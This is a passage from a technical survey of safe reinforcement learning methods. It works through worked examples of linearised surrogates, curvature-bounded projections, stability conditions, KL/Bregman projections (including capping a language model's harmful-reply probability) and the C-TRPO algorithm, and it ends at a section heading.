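The cheapest surrogate replaces the expected cost with its tangent plane at the current policy $\theta_k$:

$$J_c(\theta_k)+\nabla J_c(\theta_k)^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le d.$$

This condition describes a half-space, which takes one line of algebra to project onto. The projection needs only the current cost and its gradient, which many training algorithms already estimate. The update of Yang and colleagues, covered in a later section, relies on this projection.

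In the two-choice example, the cost is $pq$ and its limit is 0.16. The tangent plane at a policy $(a,b)$ is $ab+b(p-a)+a(q-b)$, and the true cost exceeds it by exactly $(p-a)(q-b)$.

At $(0.2,0.2)$ the surrogate is $p+q\le1$. If a training step gives $(1,1)$, the nearest point of the surrogate is $(0.5,0.5)$, where the predicted cost is 0.16 and the true cost is 0.25. The error is $0.3\times0.3=0.09$.

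Repeating the projection brings the cost closer to the limit but never down to it. Linearising again at $(0.5,0.5)$ gives $p+q\le0.82$, and the nearest point is $(0.41,0.41)$, where the cost is 0.168. The next round ends at a cost of 0.1601. The predicted cost is 0.16 each time, but both probabilities move in the same direction, so $(p-a)(q-b)$ is positive and every round ends above the limit.

The error is much smaller for short steps. From $(0.35,0.35)$, the same proposal of $(1,1)$ leads to about $(0.404,0.404)$, where the cost is about 0.163. Each probability moves by 0.054 instead of 0.3, so the step is 5.6 times shorter, and the error is 31 times smaller. For any smooth cost, the error shrinks with the square of the step, which is the main argument for keeping updates small.

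A stricter target can compensate for a small error. With a target of 0.15, the step from $(0.35,0.35)$ ends at a cost of 0.152, which is safe. The step from $(0.2,0.2)$ still ends at 0.226, which is unsafe, so the margin has to be large enough for the step size.

The surrogate also rejects safe policies. Linearized at $(0.2,0.2)$, it predicts a cost of 0.18 for $(1,0.1)$, whose true cost is 0.1. The surrogate set therefore neither contains the safe set nor lies inside it. The direction of the error depends on the cost's curvature. The tangent plane of a convex cost never overestimates it, so the surrogate set contains the whole safe set. For a concave cost, the surrogate set lies inside the safe set. The product $pq$ curves up in some directions and down in others, and a network's cost presumably does too.

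The error is easy to measure after a step. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on a method for hard safety constraints, compares predicted with actual values and plots histograms of the relative error. In the example, this error is −36% for the step from $(0.2,0.2)$ and −2% for the step from $(0.35,0.35)$. Repeated large negative errors in the cost suggest that the steps are too long.

### Adding curvature to stay inside

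If we know how sharply the cost can curve, we can add the worst case to the tangent plane. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, do this for network weights. They write each safety requirement as $g_i(\theta)\le0$ and assume that, within a radius $r$ of the current weights, the tangent plane is wrong by at most $\tfrac{\ell_i}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$. An update $\Delta\theta$ is then certainly safe if

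$$g_i(\theta_t)+\nabla g_i(\theta_t)^\top\Delta\theta+\frac{\ell_i}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2\le0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Each of these conditions describes a ball when $\ell_i>0$, so the set satisfying all of them is convex. Under the assumption, that set is an inner approximation of the safe set.

For $pq$ the constant $\ell=1$ is enough, since $|\Delta p\,\Delta q|\le\frac12(\Delta p^2+\Delta q^2)$. Starting from $(0.2,0.2)$, the surrogate set is the disc $p^2+q^2\le0.32$, and $(1,1)$ projects to $(0.4,0.4)$, exactly on the limit $pq=0.16$. With $\ell=0.5$ the projected point has $pq=0.187$, which violates the limit, while with $\ell=2$ it has $pq=0.133$, which is safe but leaves part of the allowance unused.

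The argument for staying safe is by induction. If the current weights are safe, the zero update meets every condition, so the surrogate contains at least one point. The projected update also meets every condition, so the next weights are safe too. Since the surrogate is convex and contains the zero update, projection cannot lengthen the proposed step, which keeps it within the radius where the assumption holds. To start from safe weights, Cao and colleagues take a simple controller that they know is safe and add a network whose last layer is initially zero, so the combined policy at first behaves exactly like that controller.

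They store recent weight updates, measure how each changed $g$ in test runs, and look for the new update among combinations of these, because they do not assume access to the gradient of $g$. A further curvature term covers the error of estimating slopes this way. The resulting problem has one unknown per stored update, so its size does not depend on the number of weights.

The weak point is $\ell_i$, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural policy. Cao and colleagues use the steepest change among their samples as an initial estimate. If a candidate violates a requirement, they multiply the constants by a fixed factor and project again, and they accept a candidate only once its measured $g$ is at or below zero. In practice, the safety of an accepted policy depends on this measurement, and the inequality is mainly a way to find candidates that are likely to pass.

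The measurement covers only a chosen set of safety-critical scenarios, so a policy may still fail in a scenario outside the set. The algorithm also measures the update in every iteration before projecting it. That update may be unsafe, so the method needs a simulator or some other place where an unsafe policy can run without harm.

Cao and colleagues ran two small experiments. In one, a network learned the curve $\sin x+\sin3x+\sin7x$ while its output had to stay between −1.4 and 1.4 for $x$ from −3 to 3. The curve goes outside this range in places. They used projection to enforce the limits at 64 evenly spaced points, and the trained network followed the curve inside the range and flattened out at the limits elsewhere, with no violation. A network trained with a penalty of weight 1 instead of the projection exceeded the limits.

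The other experiment used a double integrator, a point mass that a controller pushes along a line. The position and velocity had to stay within ±15 and the push within ±1. The network imitated a deliberately harmful expert, an aggressive controller with random disturbances added. The network's behaviour moved towards the expert's, but it could still bring the mass to rest from the region where the original safe controller could do so. The expert failed in a substantial part of that region.

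Cao and colleagues say the main limitation is conservativeness. The projection cuts back a proposed update but doesn't generate new directions for improving the policy. If the stored updates all point towards the limit, training may stall at a policy that is safe but mediocre.

### Surrogates that are right only in the end

A curvature term doesn't make a surrogate safe if its size is arbitrary. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace both the reward and the cost with quadratic functions of the form

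$$D^*(\theta_k)+\langle\nabla D^*(\theta_k),\theta-\theta_k\rangle+\tau\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2,$$

where $D^*$ is the cost in a sampled run and $\tau$ is any fixed positive number. With $\tau=0.1$, the surrogate for $pq$ at $(0.2,0.2)$ admits $(0.46,0.46)$, which costs 0.21. Only $\tau\ge0.5$ would make it an inner approximation.

In each iteration, the algorithm averages the new surrogate with the earlier ones to smooth out sampling noise, solves the resulting convex problem and moves part of the way to the solution. Yu and colleagues' proof concerns the end of training. They show that if the iterates have a limit point, it is almost surely a stationary point of the original problem, provided that some policy lies strictly within the limiting surrogate. They also assume either that training starts from a safe policy or that the algorithm cannot get stuck at an unsafe stationary point. At a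 stationary point, no small change improves the policy to first order without violating the safety constraint, but a better policy may exist further away.

The method does not guarantee safety during training. In one plotted run on a linear control problem, the policy started outside the limit and met it after about 100 iterations. Over 50 random repetitions, the method reached almost the same objective as a Lagrangian method (30.689 versus 30.693) with fewer policy updates, averaging 2,001 versus 7,492. However, each of its updates takes more work than a plain gradient step. The method suits training in simulation, where only the final policy matters.

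One can also fit a single convex function to the constraint over the whole region of interest and tighten the limit by the worst error of the fit. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) does this for a nonconvex set in the plane, starting with 50 samples and choosing more during the fit through 50 steps of active learning. It tries both the maximum of ten linear functions, which yields a polygon, and a small network whose output is convex in its input.

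If the margin bounds the error, the result is an inner approximation. But the margin must cover the largest error, so it shrinks the set even where the fit is accurate. The best flat fit to $pq$ on the unit square is $(p+q)/2-0.25$, which is off by 0.25 at the corners. Subtracting this margin leaves only $p+q\le0.32$. A curved convex fit can do better.

### Changing variables

The previous section showed that occupancy measures turn a curved safe set into a polytope. Control theory has a similar device for linear systems. Let the state follow $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, and let the controller see the full state and apply $u=Kx$. The system is stable exactly when some positive definite matrix $Q$ (a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues) satisfies

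$$(A+BK)Q+Q(A+BK)^\top\prec0,$$

where $\prec0$ means that all eigenvalues of the left-hand side are negative. The unknowns $K$ and $Q$ multiply each other, so the condition is not convex in the two together. But $K$ appears only in the product $KQ$. If we call this product $L$, the condition becomes

$$AQ+QA^\top+BL+L^\top B^\top\prec0,$$

which is linear in $Q$ and $L$. Such a condition is a *linear matrix inequality*. Its solutions form a convex set, and standard solvers can project onto it. The controller is then $K=LQ^{-1}$. *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* uses this substitution with a limit on how strongly disturbances may be amplified, which also becomes a linear matrix inequality.

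A small case shows what this gains. Take two state variables with $\dot x=u$, so that $\dot x=Kx$, and two stabilising controllers:

$$K_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\10&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their midpoint has an eigenvalue of $+4$, so the state grows without bound. In the new variables we can pair $K_1$ with $Q_1=\mathrm{diag}(49,1)$ and $K_2$ with $Q_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,49)$. Averaging the $Q$s and the $L$s and then dividing gives

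$$K=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.2\\0.2&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $-0.8$ and $-1.2$, which is stable. As with occupancy measures, the blend is safe because the division comes after the averaging.

The substitution is exact, but it requires $K$ to appear in a single product. In a network such as $u=W_2\tanh(W_1x)$, a nonlinear function separates two unknown matrices, so no single product contains both. Even without a network, no such substitution can work for the decentralised controllers described earlier, because their safe sets consist of many disconnected pieces.

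### Networks with convex stability conditions

Some networks allow a convex condition if we give up exactness. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) treats recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. It replaces each activation function with a range that contains it. The graph of $\tanh$, for instance, lies between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1. A controller that is stable for every function in this range is also stable for $\tanh$, but the test rejects controllers that are stable only with $\tanh$.

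After this replacement the condition still contains the inverse of an unknown matrix. Gu and colleagues linearise the inverse, and this time the error has a known sign. For single numbers, the tangent to $1/x$ at $x=1/c$ gives

$$\frac1x\ge 2c-c^2x\quad\text{for all } x>0,$$

because $1/x$ is convex. Putting the smaller right-hand side into the stability condition makes it stricter, so the solutions form a convex inner approximation of the stabilising weights. The tangent is exact at the point where it touches. When the algorithm takes a new tangent at its latest solution, that solution therefore still satisfies the condition, and the next surrogate cannot be empty.

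They projected onto this set after each gradient step and tested the method on six control tasks, including pendulums, vehicle steering and a 39-bus power grid, with three random seeds each. Ordinary policy gradient training left some starting states unstable in every task except vehicle steering, where the vehicle is stable without any control. The projected controllers were stable in all six. On three tasks they reached their best performance after a single step, which suggests that most of the performance came from the projection, which uses the system's equations.

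*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) extends the approach to networks whose hidden values solve an equation, and Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, add limits on the effect of disturbances. They adapt a more elaborate change of variables from linear control. Their convex condition is equivalent to the test they start from, but that test is only sufficient for stability. The training loop checks whether any certificate covers the new weights. If not, it projects in the new variables to find a certificate, then moves the original weights to the nearest weights that the certificate covers. Training directly in the new variables gave more variable results and sudden drops in reward.

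A controller with 16 activation units was trained to balance an inverted pendulum with as little control effort as possible. It used about a tenth of the effort of a linear controller with the same stability guarantee. Unconstrained networks used almost none, because they learned to do nothing and let the pendulum fall.

The method is hard to scale because the projection's computing time grows with the sixth power of the number of system states and activation units combined. Doubling both multiplies the time by 64, and going from 16 units to 1,600 on the pendulum would multiply it by several hundred billion. Training also went worse with more units, with an average control cost of 0.05 for 16 units and 0.27 for 32, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needs a model of the system with stated error bounds, and its guarantee covers stability and similar properties, not an arbitrary expected cost.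 These conditions cannot yet be met for large networks.

### Star-shaped sets and separate pieces

A nonconvex set can still have the useful property of being *star-shaped*, or star-convex, around a centre, which means that the segment from the centre to any point of the set stays inside the set. A convex set is star-shaped around each of its points. The safe set $pq\le0.16$ is star-shaped around $(0,0)$, because multiplying both probabilities by $t\in[0,1]$ multiplies the cost by $t^2\le1$.

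This suggests shrinking an unsafe policy towards the centre until it meets the limit, instead of projecting it. The policy $(1,1)$ then moves to $(0.4,0.4)$, a distance of 0.85, compared with 0.82 to the nearest safe points. Shrinking moves the policy slightly further but removes the jump. Projection sends $(1,0.99)$ and $(0.99,1)$ to opposite ends of the safe set, while shrinking sends them to about $(0.402,0.398)$ and $(0.398,0.402)$. Shrinking requires a known safe centre and a star-shaped safe set, which a set in several pieces never is.

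*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh et al., 2025) shows why the shape matters when an agent has to learn the limit from noisy observations. It studies problems in which reward and cost are linear in known features of the state and action, and every action must be safe. If the available actions are star-shaped around a known safe one, a small change in the estimated limit changes the set of permitted actions only slightly. Otherwise a small change can have a large effect. Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, and larger is better. If the estimate permits actions up to 0.67, the best choice is 0.67, but if it permits them only up to 0.66, the best choice is 1/3.

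A car merging at an intersection is a practical example. It can drive slowly and let the traffic pass or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but anything in between risks a collision. These two safe modes are disjoint, so the safe set is neither convex nor star-shaped. Roknilamouki and colleagues require only a small ball of available actions around the known safe action and, close to the cost limit, short segments leading back towards that action. Their algorithm first explores inside the ball until its estimate is stable. Halving the ball's radius roughly quadruples the exploration needed.

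In a simulated merging task with 2,000 exploration episodes, the gap to the best safe policy grew more slowly than the number of episodes, and the car never broke its lane-keeping limit. A separate module had already removed the actions that would cause collisions, so the lack of violations is evidence only about lane keeping.

If the pieces are known and each is convex, an action can be projected exactly by projecting it onto each piece and keeping the nearest result. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) reduces the computation this takes for controllers with many pieces. A classifier estimates the distance from the network's proposed action to each polyhedron, and the last layer projects onto the one with the smallest estimate. Checks rule out empty polyhedra and leave a safe action unchanged. The output is therefore safe however badly the classifier is trained, although a poor classifier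 may send the action to a more distant piece. In the earlier example where $p\le0.2$ and $p\ge0.8$ were safe, it might move $p=0.45$ to 0.8 instead of 0.2.

This guarantee is stronger than that of a linearised cost, but it assumes the pieces are given. Chung and Kousik compute them from known piecewise linear dynamics or from a small value network, and tested the method on double integrators.

In *Non-convex Policy Search Using Variational Inequalities*, Zhan, Bou-Ammar and Taylor work directly with nonconvex constraints on policy parameters. A variational inequality generalises the angle test for projections, and its solution is a point from which no permitted direction is an improvement. They give two iterative algorithms, prove convergence with noisy estimates, and report better performance than earlier methods on six simulated systems. Proofs of this type usually assume that the set has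 positive reach, which is much weaker than convexity but hard to check for a deep network.

### Measuring what an inner approximation gives up

An inner approximation is safe by construction, so the remaining question is what it excludes. In the two-choice example we can calculate this exactly, with the earlier return of 1 for a careful visit and 2 for a risky one:

| Set | Share of safe area kept | Best return inside |
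|---|---|---|
| True safe set, $pq\le0.16$ | 100% | 1.16 |
| Tangent at $(0.4,0.4)$: $p+q\le0.8$ | 71% | 0.80 |
| Tangent at $(0.8,0.2)$: $0.2p+0.8q\le0.32$ | 61% | 1.15 |
| Disc from the curvature term: $p^2+q^2\le0.32$ | 55% | 0.64 |
| Cap on risk-taking: $q\le0.16$ | 35% | 1.16 |
| Flat fit with margin: $p+q\le0.32$ | 11% | 0.32 |

All five surrogates are convex and lie inside the safe set. The cap on $q$ keeps barely a third of the area but loses no return, while the tangent at $(0.4,0.4)$ keeps twice as much area and loses almost a third of the return. The return depends on whether the surrogate includes the region where good policies are. The disc is less restrictive than it looks because the method of Cao and colleagues builds a new disc around each new policy.

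Volume becomes a worse guide as the number of dimensions grows. A surrogate that keeps 99% of the width in each of 1,000 dimensions keeps only 0.004% of the volume. Volume remains useful for comparing methods on small systems. Chung and Kousik certified safe sets more than three times as large as those from an earlier verification method. The earlier method used an approximate test that could flag safe points as violations, then shrank the set to exclude them. Chung and Kousik check each suspected violation exactly before acting on it. Much of the volume lost by the earlier method was therefore due to its verification, not to the shape of the surrogate.

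For a larger network, we can collect policies that tests have shown to be safe, count how many the surrogate rejects, and record how far the projection moves them. With the tangent at $(0.4,0.4)$ as the surrogate, for example, the projection moves the safe policy $(1,0.1)$ to $(0.8,0)$, so the robot visits less often with no gain in safety.

Measuring how much return is lost to the constraint requires comparing networks that differ only in whether they are constrained. Junnarkar and colleagues trained the same type of network with and without the projection, alongside a linear controller with the same guarantee. If the unconstrained network earns a much higher return, it may be unsafe, as were the pendulum networks that did nothing. The surrogate is too tight only if some of that extra return comes from policies that pass an independent safety test.

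## Choosing the distance that defines the nearest safe policy

The nearest safe policy depends on how we measure distance. Euclidean distance treats a rise in an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 the same as a rise from 0 to 0.01, although the first barely changes the policy's behaviour and the second adds an action it never took before. Other distances weigh these changes differently, which affects how useful the projected policy is and how much errors in the input change it.

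### Bregman divergences

Take a strictly convex, differentiable function $F$. Its *Bregman divergence* is

$$D_F(x,y)=F(x)-\big[F(y)+\nabla F(y)^\top(x-y)\big],$$

the height of $F$ at $x$ above its tangent plane at $y$. A strictly convex function lies above its tangent planes, so the divergence is positive unless $x=y$.

With $F(x)=\frac12\|x\|^2$ the gradient at $y$ is $y$ itself, and the formula reduces to $\frac12\|x-y\|^2$. Minimising this gives the ordinary Euclidean projection. With $F(x)=\sum_i x_i\log x_i$ the gradient has entries $\log y_i+1$, and

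$$D_F(x,y)=\sum_i x_i\log\frac{x_i}{y_i}-\sum_i x_i+\sum_i y_i.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are probability distributions, the last two sums cancel and leave the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When $x$ is close to $y$, this divergence is approximately $\frac12\sum_i(x_i-y_i)^2/y_i$, a squared Euclidean distance that weights each squared change by $1/y_i$. By this approximation, adding 0.01 to a probability of 0.01 counts fifty times as much as adding it to a probability of 0.5.

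Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015) already used a projection of this kind in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*. They first update the policy parameters without constraints, then apply a Bregman projection onto the parameters that meet the safety constraints. Their $F$ is quadratic, so the distance is weighted Euclidean.

### Three replies

Suppose a language model answers a prompt with one of three replies, with probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The third reply is harmful, and its probability must not exceed 0.1. Both projections lower it to exactly 0.1, but they distribute the freed probability differently:

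| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Euclidean projection | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| KL projection | 0.5625 | 0.3375 | 0.1 |

The Euclidean projection adds 0.05 to each harmless reply. The KL projection multiplies both by 1.125, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3.

To derive the second result, let $q$ be the original distribution, $c_i$ the cost of reply $i$ and $d$ the limit. We minimise $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$ subject to $\sum_i p_i=1$ and $\sum_i c_ip_i\le d$. With multipliers $\nu$ and $\lambda\ge0$ for the two conditions, setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives

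$$\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}+1+\nu+\lambda c_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{-\lambda c_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{-\lambda c_j}}.$$

This is *exponential reweighting*. If $q$ already meets the limit, $\lambda=0$ and nothing changes. Otherwise we raise $\lambda$ until the expected cost equals $d$. The expected cost keeps falling as $\lambda$ grows, so we can find the right value with a one-dimensional search. In the example, $e^{-\lambda}=4/9$. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and about 0.089, and dividing by their sum gives $(0.5625, 0.3375, 0.1)$.

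With three replies, the two projections give almost the same policy. They differ much more when there are a thousand: a sensible one with probability 0.8, a harmful one with probability 0.2, and 998 strings of gibberish with probability practically zero. The Euclidean projection divides the freed 0.1 equally among the 999 harmless replies, so the model now produces gibberish about a tenth of the time. The KL projection gives practically all of the freed 0.1 to the sensible reply.

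The visit frequencies differ in a similar way for the two-choice robot. Under the policy $(0.99, 0.9)$, it stays out in 1% of runs, visits carefully in 9.9% and takes the risk in 89.1%. Both projections lower the frequency of taking the risk to 16%, so the resulting policies are equally safe, but their returns differ. After the Euclidean projection, the robot stays out in about 38% of runs and earns a return of 0.78. After the KL projection, it stays out in only about 8%, because the original policy nearly always entered, and earns 1.08.

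For a language model, expected harm is a weighted sum of the probabilities of whole replies, so the safe set is convex over distributions of whole replies. It is generally not convex over the probabilities of single tokens, because a reply's probability is a product of these, like the robot's $pq$. It is not convex over the model's weights either.

There are far too many replies to reweight one by one, but we can still sample from the projected distribution. We draw a reply from the model, keep it with probability $e^{-\lambda c_i}$, and otherwise draw again. In the example, we keep the harmful reply four out of every nine times we draw it. The procedure needs a cost score for every drawn reply, and its guarantee is only as good as the scorer. Training the network to imitate the projected distribution avoids the repeated draws, but the match is only approximate, so the trained network may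 exceed the limit.

### When the projection exists and what it guarantees

*Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) restates the standard theorem that every starting point in the interior of the domain of $F$ has exactly one Bregman projection onto the safe set if that set is closed and convex and contains at least one interior point of the domain. The theorem requires $F$ to be a *Legendre function*, which means that it is strictly convex and smooth inside its domain and becomes infinitely steep at the edge. Both examples are Legendre functions.

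The word "interior" matters for KL because the divergence is infinite if the new policy gives positive probability to something the old policy never did. The robot's policy $(1,1)$ takes the risk on every run, so every safe policy is infinitely far from it and it has no KL projection. A softmax output layer avoids exact zeros, but a policy that is nearly certain to do harm provides very little information about which safe behaviour to favour.

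Bregman projections have their own version of Pythagoras' theorem. Let $\hat x$ be the projection of $y$ onto a convex set $S$. Then for every $c$ in $S$,

$$D_F(c,y)\ \ge\ D_F(c,\hat x)+D_F(\hat x,y).$$

For the proof, take a short step from $\hat x$ towards $c$. Convexity keeps the step inside $S$, so it cannot reduce the divergence from $y$, and the slope in that direction cannot be negative:

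$$\langle\nabla F(\hat x)-\nabla F(y),\,c-\hat x\rangle\ge0.$$

Bauschke, Wang and colleagues (2007) give this condition as a test for the projection in *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets*. For Euclidean distance, it is the angle test from earlier. If we expand the three divergences using their definition, $D_F(c,y)-D_F(c,\hat x)-D_F(\hat x,y)$ equals the inner product above, which proves the inequality.

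So projecting an unsafe policy brings it closer to every safe policy, including the best one, even if nobody knows which one that is. In the three-reply example, the divergence of the safe policy $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ from the model's policy falls from 0.224 to 0.107 after the projection. The inequality guarantees a fall of at least 0.037, which is the divergence between the projected policy and the original. Methods that project onto several sets in turn rely on the same property.

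### Why the order of the arguments matters

$D_F(x,y)$ and $D_F(y,x)$ usually differ. The projections above put the new policy first. If we ban the harmful reply altogether, this order gives $(0.625, 0.375, 0)$ as the nearest permitted distribution. Putting the old policy first introduces the term $0.2\log(0.2/0)$, which makes every permitted distribution infinitely far away, so there is no projection.

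The two orders give the same answer when the constraint caps a single reply, but different answers when harms are graded. Suppose the three replies have costs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the expected cost is limited to 0.2. The projection is about $(0.685, 0.229, 0.085)$ with the new policy first and about $(0.694, 0.211, 0.094)$ with the old policy first. The second order leaves more probability on the worst reply because its solution divides each $q_i$ by $1+\lambda(c_i-d)$, which penalises high costs less sharply than an exponential does.

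The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also changes the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues describe an update that can be computed in two equivalent ways, either by taking a gradient step and then applying a Bregman projection, or by improving the objective while penalising divergence from the old policy. With KL reversed, the two are not equivalent. Reversing it in the projection gives the existing algorithm MPO, while reversing it in the penalty gives roughly the objective of trust region policy optimization. Describing a method as "projecting under KL" is therefore incomplete without the order.

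### Projection can now magnify errors

Bregman divergences generally don't satisfy the triangle inequality. Even squared Euclidean distance violates it, since the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. A more serious problem for safety work is that Bregman projections can be expansive, moving two points farther apart, even when the set is convex.

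The policies $(0.02, 0.01, 0.97)$ and $(0.01, 0.02, 0.97)$ almost always give the harmful reply. Their KL projections are $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$. KL projection multiplies both the Euclidean distance and the KL divergence between the two policies by thirty. Their Euclidean projections, $(0.455, 0.445, 0.1)$ and $(0.445, 0.455, 0.1)$, are the same Euclidean distance apart as the original policies.

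The KL projection preserves the ratio between the harmless replies' probabilities, even when that ratio is unreliable. If we estimate the ratio from 100 sampled replies, of which only three are harmless, the estimate is mostly noise. The projection multiplies the harmless replies' probabilities by $0.9/(1-q_3)$, where $q_3$ is the probability of the harmful reply. This factor is only 1.125 at the original $q_3=0.2$. It is smaller when the policy is close to the limit, which is a reason to project often.

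Bauschke and colleagues prove that when the set is convex, the projection still varies continuously with the starting point. Small enough errors therefore have small effects, but no single factor bounds the effect for all starting points.

### Nonconvex sets under other distances

A different Bregman distance cannot remove the ties and jumps of a nonconvex safe set when the new point comes first in the distance. Bauschke and colleagues prove a counterpart of Motzkin's theorem for this case. If $F$ is a Legendre function that grows faster than linearly, and the set is closed and lies inside the domain of $F$, then every starting point has a unique projection if and only if the set is convex. They also show that the starting points with more than one projection have zero total volume if $F$ has positive curvature everywhere, but the projection can still jump near those points, as it can with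 Euclidean distance.

In the two-choice example, we can define the distance as the sum of the KL divergences for the choice to enter and the choice to take the risk. Under this distance, $(0.9,0.9)$ still has two nearest safe policies, at about $(0.78,0.21)$ and $(0.21,0.78)$.

The KL divergence between the frequencies of whole runs gives a single nearest safe policy, about $(0.56,0.29)$. It counts a difference in risk-taking only in the runs where the robot enters. This result does not contradict the theorem, because the measure is a Bregman divergence in visit frequencies, where the safe set is convex, but not in $(p,q)$. The choice of coordinates therefore matters more than the choice of $F$.

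When the arguments of KL are reversed, a set can have unique nearest points without being convex. In *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances*, Bauschke, Macklem and Wang (2010) give the example of the curved arc $(e^t,e^{2t})$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. The arc is not convex, but every pair of positive numbers has a unique nearest point on it under reversed KL. This is because uniqueness here depends on the set's shape after taking logarithms, which turns the arc into a straight segment.

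The same trick works on the robot's safe set, because $pq\le0.16$ becomes $\log p+\log q\le\log0.16$, which is a half-plane in $\log p$ and $\log q$. Reversed KL, applied to $p$ and $q$ in the form that keeps the two extra sums, gives $(0.4,0.4)$ as the only nearest safe policy to $(1,1)$. It sends $(1,0.99)$ to about $(0.405,0.395)$ instead of jumping to one end. This works because the cost is a product of $p$ and $q$. With the cost $p(1-p)$ from the partial-observation example, the safe set has two separate pieces, which stay separate after taking logarithms.

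### Building the limit into the distance

A projection method lets the policy leave the safe set and then brings it back. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, instead design a distance under which every unsafe policy is infinitely far away. Their starting point is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a training method that chooses the policy with the best estimated improvement within a small KL divergence $\delta$ of the current one. This neighbourhood is the *trust region*. Their own method, constrained TRPO or C-TRPO, adds a barrier to the function that generates the divergence:

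$$\Phi(\eta)=\sum_{s,a}\eta(s,a)\log\pi(a|s)+\beta\,\phi\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$. The first term generates TRPO's KL divergence, averaged over the states the policy visits. In the second term, $m=d-J_c(\pi)$ is the margin below the cost limit, $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the barrier, and $\phi$ is a convex function, such as $-\log m$ or $m\log m$, that becomes infinitely steep as $m$ shrinks to zero. The expected cost is linear in $\eta$, so $\Phi$ is convex in $\eta$ and generates a Bregman divergence.

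For $\phi(m)=m\log m$, moving from a policy with margin $m_k$ to one with margin $m$ adds $\beta$ times

$$m_k\log\frac{m_k}{m}-m_k+m$$

to the divergence. This term grows without bound as $m$ approaches 0. If the robot's current cost is 0.10, its margin is 0.06. With $\beta=1$, a move to a cost of 0.13 adds 0.012, a move to 0.154 adds 0.084, and a move to the limit of 0.16 adds infinity. Whatever finite $\delta$ we choose, the trust region contains only policies with a positive margin. If training starts from such a policy, each update leads to another, so the exact method never leaves the safe set.

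Nobody can run the exact method, because it needs the expected cost of each candidate policy before that policy has run. Milosevic and colleagues replace the change in cost with an estimate from the current policy's runs, which is correct to first order, like the tangent plane discussed earlier. Their practical version also puts the new policy first. With $m\log m$, which they use in their experiments, the barrier term becomes

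$$m\log\frac{m}{m_k}-m+m_k,$$

and at $m=0$ this is just $m_k$. The robot with a margin of 0.06 now meets a barrier of height 0.06 at the limit, not an infinite one. The algorithm still rejects steps beyond the *estimated* limit, but a step may come arbitrarily close to it whenever $\beta m_k$ is smaller than $\delta$. A small error in the estimate is then enough for a violation. The function $-\log m$ would keep the barrier infinite in either order, although it would not correct the estimate.

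When the policy becomes unsafe, C-TRPO stops optimizing the reward and only reduces the cost. It resumes normal training once the cost is below 80% of the limit, which keeps it from switching back and forth at the boundary.

Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps with exact gradients, a policy that starts safe stays safe and its return converges to the best safe return. If several safe policies achieve this return, training converges to the one nearest to the starting policy under the new divergence. Training therefore in effect projects the starting policy onto the set of optimal safe policies. The proof assumes finitely many states and a parametrisation that can represent every policy, conditions that large networks do not meet.

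### How the constrained trust region performs

The experiments cover eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, each with a cost limit of 25. In four tasks, a robot earns reward for distance and incurs cost for moving too fast. In the other four, it has to navigate without entering unsafe states. Milosevic and colleagues trained C-TRPO and nine other algorithms for 10 million steps on each task, with five random seeds. They recorded final return and cost, as well as *cost regret*, the total amount by which the policies exceeded the limit during training.

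C-TRPO's aggregate final cost is below the limit, but its results vary by task. Its final cost was below 25 on five tasks and above 25 on three navigation tasks, reaching 27.1 on PointPush, 29.6 on PointGoal and 36.8 on CarButton. On those three tasks, the estimated divergence therefore did not exclude unsafe policies as the divergence is supposed to.

C-TRPO had a cost regret of 244 on the ant task, against 1,324 for constrained policy optimization, which uses the ordinary trust region and adds a linearised cost limit. On the half-cheetah task the figures were 105 and 1,142. The two methods had almost the same returns on both tasks. C-TRPO's cost regret was only slightly lower on PointGoal (2,460 against 2,532) and slightly higher on CarButton. The projection method of Yang and colleagues had about the same cost regret as C-TRPO on the ant task, but its return was 1,710, against 3,099 for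 C-TRPO.

Part of the gain could come from the recovery rule, so Milosevic and colleagues also added that rule to constrained policy optimization and removed it from C-TRPO. C-TRPO still had the lower cost regret. They also added random noise to the cost estimates on the ant task, and cost regret increased with the noise. This agrees with the analysis above, which attributes the remaining violations to estimation.

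### Following the central path

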